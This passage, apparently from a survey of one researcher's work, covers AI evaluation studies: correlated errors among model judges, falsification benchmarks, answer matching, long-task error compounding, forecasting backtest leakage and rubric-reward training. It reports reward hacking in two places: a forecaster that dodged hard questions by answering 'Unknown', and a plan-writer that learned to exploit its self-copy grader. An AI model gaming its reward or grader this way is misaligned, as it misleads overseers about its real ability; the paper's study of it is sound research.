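The trend itself has held up well in concurrent work by Kim and colleagues, who found that more accurate models shared more errors even after controlling for developer and, where known, architecture and size. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Like Goel's team, Kim and colleagues also used the Hugging Face leaderboard, so the two papers' evidence is not fully independent.

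In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three much newer models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges of which of two responses was better. (Ser-Nam Lim had co-written the 2022 unlearning paper with Goel.) On 400 pairs of responses, the three averaged 92% accuracy, compared with 66% for five small open models, but their errors were also more correlated, at 0.56 against 0.20. By the usual formula for correlated votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ their average error correlation, the three provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

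Faulty answer keys could explain part of this. If a reference label is wrong, good judges that give the right answer will all be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that label errors were not the main source of shared mistakes, but it tested small models on numerical estimates. Judges that are 92% accurate make so few errors that even a small number of bad labels could matter. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause.

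A larger panel of judges does not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families together provided about as much information as two independent votes. On one set of language-inference questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The reference answers were majority votes among 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

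Models also share errors outside multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people, even though forecasters who follow the same news will be surprised by the same events.

### Finding mistakes and grading answers

An independent overseer must also be able to find mistakes. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, tested this ability with REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 faulty programs submitted to programming contests. The model receives the problem and a faulty program, and must write code that produces a valid input on which the program fails. The evaluator runs the faulty program and a correct one on that input and compares their outputs. Shiven Sinha led the experiments, while Goel helped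 design the benchmark and co-led the writing. The paper appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in 2025.

The best model in early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke fewer than 9% of the faulty programs, although its contest rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the problems. Showing it a correct solution raised its success rate only to 9.3%.

The gap between 9% and 48% is real, but the two tasks were not equally hard. The team favoured programs that had passed many tests before failing and removed those that random inputs could easily break. The 48% is also estimated from ratings rather than measured. OpenAI has released several generations of models since o3-mini, so both figures may be out of date.

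*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, a July 2025 preprint by Chandak, Goel and colleagues, showed that a model can answer many multiple-choice questions from the options alone. A small model trained to pick the right option without seeing the question scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%, and 83% on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question.

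In their alternative, answer matching, the model writes its own answer without seeing any options, and a second model checks whether it means the same as a reference answer. The team measured how closely several grading methods agreed with a rule-based checker on a set of mathematics problems, with 1 as perfect agreement. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, about 400 times as large, scored 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference, and multiple choice scored 0.26. On two other benchmarks, recent matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with one another.

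This also reduces the problem with similar judges, since a matcher does not have to rely on its own beliefs about the answer. The team saw no sign that matchers favoured their own model family. The method changed the ranking of several models and cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores fell by more than 20 points, and the best of the mid-2025 models tested reached about 60%.

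Answer matching needs questions with one clear answer, and more than half of the original multiple-choice questions lacked one. The method is also unsuitable for tasks such as translation or proving theorems. The team did not test whether a model could get vague or multiple answers past the matcher. This risk matters more when the method serves as a training reward, as it did in Goel's later work.

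### Long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a preprint from September 2025, argues that short questions can also hide progress. Goel was a joint first author with Akshit Sinha and Arvindh Arun. He conceived the project and led the planning of the experiments.

The argument begins with simple arithmetic. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, it completes H steps without error with probability p to the power H. The length at which its chance of success falls to s is therefore

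H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a 50% chance of success, the task length H is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a short test but makes the feasible task ten times as long.

This assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. To see what happens in practice, the team gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied all the necessary knowledge, and the task required no planning. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in this test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

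Errors also became more frequent as the task went on. The team varied the number of past mistakes in the conversation history and found that models made more new mistakes when the history contained more old ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better but still showed the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

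The last test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each step had the same independent chance of error, GPT-5's result would imply about 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude's about 99.95%, a difference too small to show up on an ordinary benchmark. All four models date from 2025 and have newer successors, so the ranking is out of date.

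The task is artificial, and a simple program could do it perfectly. Sinha and colleagues say success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent must choose among many actions and can sometimes undo its mistakes. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including simulated household tasks and online shopping.

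## Forecasting, research planning and present role, 2025–2026

In 2025 Goel also began to work on forecasting. Questions about the future are useful for testing models because the answers cannot be in the training data. But the events can take months or years to happen, so researchers usually rely on backtesting, which means asking a model about events that have already happened but that it should not know about.

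### How tests leak the future

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues that information from after the forecast date gets into tests of these models in ways that are easy to miss. Goel and Daniel Paleka of ETH Zurich were joint first authors of the paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026.

Some backtest questions give away their answers because only one answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model tested in 2025 can use the test date to rule out "yes" without any information about her health. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier test set had a similar flaw, as did at least 10% in another.

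Search engines also leak information about later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date gained that association only in 2021. One result was misdated. Another was old but probably ranked highly because of what happened later, and filtering by publication date cannot fix that.

A model's official knowledge cutoff is not a safe boundary either. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but it gave the date of a Biden–Xi meeting in November 2023 when a prompt told it that its cutoff was November. (Paleka and colleagues note that it may have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit in October.)

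A forecasting test without leaks can still give misleading scores. A model may copy human forecasts it finds online, or it may stake all its answers on one guess. If it has to forecast American politics in 2025 as if it were 2023, it can pick one presidential winner and answer every other question on that assumption. Half the time, this will probably put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of a model whose forecasts reflected the uncertainty.

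The paper recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the test date, searching archives with reliable dates, and treating a model's release date as its knowledge cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (August 2026) cites the paper and covers how to measure such leaks and adjust scores for them.

Paleka and colleagues were also sceptical of claims that language models already matched human forecasters. Their scepticism was reasonable in 2025 but is now out of date. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Outcomes cannot leak in a live contest because the events have not happened yet. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.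 Most of these are specialised systems, and general-purpose models are about six months behind. The warnings about leaks still apply to backtests, which researchers need for quick comparisons and for training.

### Turning news into training questions

For their next forecasting project, Goel, Nikhil Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and built a dataset for it called OpenForesight. They described both in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), which appeared at ICML in 2026 under the title *Curating the Future*. Chandak is listed first, but he and Goel contributed equally.

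Most earlier work took its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. These markets supply few questions. Most are yes-or-no, so a model with bad reasoning is right about half the time and training rewards it anyway. The questions also favour certain topics. According to *OpenForecaster*, the team's forum post about the project, sports make up 81% of the questions in one popular benchmark. The team wanted open-ended questions, for which the model must generate the possible answers itself.

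They started with 248,321 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by *Forbes*, CNN, the *Hindustan Times*, Deutsche Welle and the *Irish Times*. The language model DeepSeek-v3 wrote up to three questions per article, each with background, rules for settling the answer, and the answer. A typical question was who would become Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025, which the team generated in the same way from a later *Guardian* article. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, then checked the questions, chose the best one from each article and rewrote any text that gave away the answer.

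| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Generated from the articles | 744,963 |
| Judged valid | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Leaked answers removed | 150,500 |
| Unsuitable answer types, such as numbers, removed | 62,279 |
| Settled after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the selected questions leaked the answer in their own text, despite instructions to avoid this. Rewriting and rejecting questions removed about 90% of these leaks, and a simple text search caught the rest.

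Filtering the questions mattered more than their number. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for leaked answers. Training on the same number of questions with the leaks removed improved its forecasting, and 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more, with a third as much training. The dataset, including the test questions, cost about $3,000 to make.

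For each question, the system also searches an archive of about a million news articles and gives the model the five most relevant passages published at least a month before the resolution date. The archive consists of fixed monthly snapshots, so it does not include later edits. Retrieval raised accuracy by 9–18% across the models tested.

The team then trained the starting model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote eight answers and gave a probability for each. Another model checked whether the answers matched the real outcome, using the answer matching method from Goel and Chandak's earlier work. Training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The team added about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, because training only on open-ended questions did not improve performance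 on yes-or-no ones.

### Why honesty pays

The score had to reward both accuracy and calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predictions come true. If the model gives an answer with probability q, it earns

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and
- −q² if it is wrong.

This is a version of the Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting. A confident right answer scores close to 1, a confident wrong answer scores close to −1, and an answer given a stated probability of zero always scores 0.

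Suppose the answer actually has a chance p of being right. The average score is then

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term penalizes any gap between the stated probability q and the true probability p, so the average score is highest when q equals p. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.09 on average if its stated probability is 30%, but −0.27 if it is 90%. When q equals p, the average score is p², so the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

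However, p² is tiny for hard questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores an average of 0.0025 if the model states a probability of 5%, and loses points on average if it states more than 10%. Answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero scores almost as high and carries no risk. After training on this score alone, the model did that on about 40% of the questions, and so stopped looking for answers to the hard ones.

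Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for every correct answer. The 5% guess then earns 0.0525 points on average, 21 times as much as before. The bonus does not depend on q, so misstating its confidence still doesn't raise the model's average score. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy rose. Rewarding accuracy alone did not work, because the reward then ignored the model's stated probabilities, and its Brier score dropped below zero.

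### Results against larger models

The final test had 302 questions drawn from five news outlets that had not supplied training data, and covered events from May to August 2025. The Qwen3 models came out in April 2025, so their training data could not have included these events. OpenForecaster-8B had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but less accurate than some other large models.

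On 86 questions from FutureX, an outside benchmark, the model had the highest accuracy by a wide margin. It did less well on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where it beat DeepSeek-R1 but was clearly behind GPT-OSS-120B. The same training also raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 25 percentage points, so the data is useful for more than one family of models. All the models it was compared with date from 2025 or earlier.

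The improvement in calibration carried over to science and general-knowledge questions unrelated to forecasting. This could help a model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong.

The evidence on logical consistency is weaker. For example, a consistent forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to one. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency, but its detailed results and the forum post give only 15% and 4%. On the check for opposite events, the trained model was worse than the original by 46% and 37%.

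The project follows much of the advice in the pitfalls paper, but one of that paper's objections still applies. Questions written after an event tend to reveal that something happened. For example, asking who will become Ukraine's new prime minister by a certain date implies that there will probably be one. Every model gets the same hint, so the ranking may well be sound, but the accuracy figures could overstate how well the models would do on questions written in advance. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that newspapers report some events late. For the test set, they used a model with web search to find when each answer first became available, then reviewed the questions by hand.

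### Forecasting day by day

OpenForecaster makes one prediction per question, whereas a human forecaster would keep revising it as news arrives. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability to revise in AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act over many steps. The test replays the period from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026, with new articles each simulated day. The agent decides what to search for, which of 330 forecasts to revise and when to move on to the next day. ICML listed *FutureSim* as an oral presentation.

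Agents can assign probabilities to up to five outcomes, so the team extended the scoring rule. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors over the listed outcomes and the true one. In one forecast of Nepal's next prime minister, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave Balendra Shah 34% and four others 18%, 12%, 8% and 5%. That forecast would score about 0.51 if Shah took office and −0.17 if someone not on the list did.

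GPT-5.5 did best, but its top answer was right only 25% of the time. It was also overconfident, giving 27% of its wrong final answers a probability of at least 50%. The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored below zero in their standard setups, so they would have done better by making no predictions. Better tools and memory management raised some of them above zero.

In another experiment, reported on the project's website, every agent started with the same poor forecasts. Three improved as news came in, but none got back to a score of zero, which suggests that they stayed too close to the initial forecasts.

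Naming an outcome from scratch is much harder than putting a probability on a given one, so the 25% is consistent with the tournament results. Some questions also had betting markets, which allowed a rough comparison with people. GPT-5.5 was sometimes ahead of the market on the Super Bowl but far behind it on the Grammys. These are only a few cases, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5.

### Learning to plan research

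Goel's other large project of this period, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), came from an internship at Meta. The paper lists his contribution as work done at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its acknowledgements mention the internship, which a third-party copy of his homepage dates to June 2025. The paper appeared at ICML in 2026.

The team wanted to train a model to write research plans. A forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, but the only sure way to check a plan is to carry it out, which is slow and expensive and in medicine may be unethical. The team instead used a rubric, a list of specific criteria for grading an open-ended answer.

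The rubrics came from published papers. For each paper, Llama-4-Maverick wrote research goals, each with 15 criteria that a good plan should meet and a reference solution. Claude 4 Sonnet then cut each set of criteria to ten and picked the best example from each paper. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models rely on when they use software tools. Its criteria included stated requirements, such as full automation, and things a good researcher would think of unprompted, such as a rule for when to stop revising. The machine learning part of the dataset has 6,872 training goals, and other parts draw on medical papers and on recent preprints in eight fields.

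The model being trained, Qwen3-30B, is given only the goal. A copy of the same model that stays fixed during training grades the plan using the rubric and the reference solution. For each criterion, the grader lists any violations of seven general guidelines in the relevant part of the plan, such as vagueness, overlooked flaws or needless cost. The criterion counts as met only if the list is empty. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus a penalty if the plan exceeds 750 words.

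A model can learn from a grader no more capable than itself because the grader has a rubric, and checking a plan against a list is easier than working out what should be on the list. In trials with a smaller model, the full method raised the share of criteria met from 12.0% to 29.7%. The share reached only 20.9% without the paper-specific rubrics and 19.8% without the general guidelines. Training the model to imitate reference solutions lowered the share to 3.4%. The model picked up their style but began to ignore explicit requirements.

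In the main test, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts assessed the plans for each goal, spending 45 minutes each. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original's for 2. The ratings were closer, at 7.9 out of 10 for the trained model and 7.3 for the original. The experts also judged 84% of the rubric criteria to be necessary for a good plan. The conference version, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, adds a comparison with the much larger Grok-4-Thinking, in which experts preferred the trained model's plans for 59.6% of goals.

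### Can a model grade itself?

Goel's earlier work had found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and here the grader began as a copy of the model it was grading. The model could therefore have learned to write plans that the grader would score highly even if they weren't good.

The team used several safeguards to keep scores from rising without better plans. The grader scored each plan against a rubric of requirements from a real paper, and a word limit stopped the model from raising its score by writing more. The grader also had to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it, because it was otherwise too lenient. The most important safeguard was tracking progress with a stronger model from another company, Claude 4 Sonnet. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising but Claude's no longer kept pace, a sign that the model was learning to exploit its grader,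 so the team used the version from step 100. The expert study, done last, is the best evidence that the improvement is real.

But some of the grader's bias did affect the trained model. The copy's ratings of the plans' cost-effectiveness rose, while Claude's fell. The experts agreed with Claude, preferring the trained model's plan only 36% of the time on feasibility and 44% on clarity.

Outside machine learning, the evidence comes entirely from a jury of three AI models: GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The abstract reports relative gains of 12–22%. The jury is a weak substitute for experts, as its agreement with them on machine learning plans was 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude also helped choose the rubrics and the stopping point, so it was not independent.

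The model trained on medical papers did better on the preprint goals than the model trained on preprints. Goel and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned what makes research plans good in general. It may also have learned what AI graders score highly in general, and it is hard to tell how much each explains the result without experts in those fields to judge the plans.

The experts were also judging plans that nobody had carried out. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this. They also point out that a developer training the most capable model would have no stronger model to check it against, and would need human experts throughout.

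### Present role

Goel was still a doctoral student in July 2026, according to *Safety- and Efficiency- aligned Learning*, the page of Jonas Geiping's research group at ELLIS Institute Tübingen. The May 2026 paper *FutureSim* gives his affiliations as the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.
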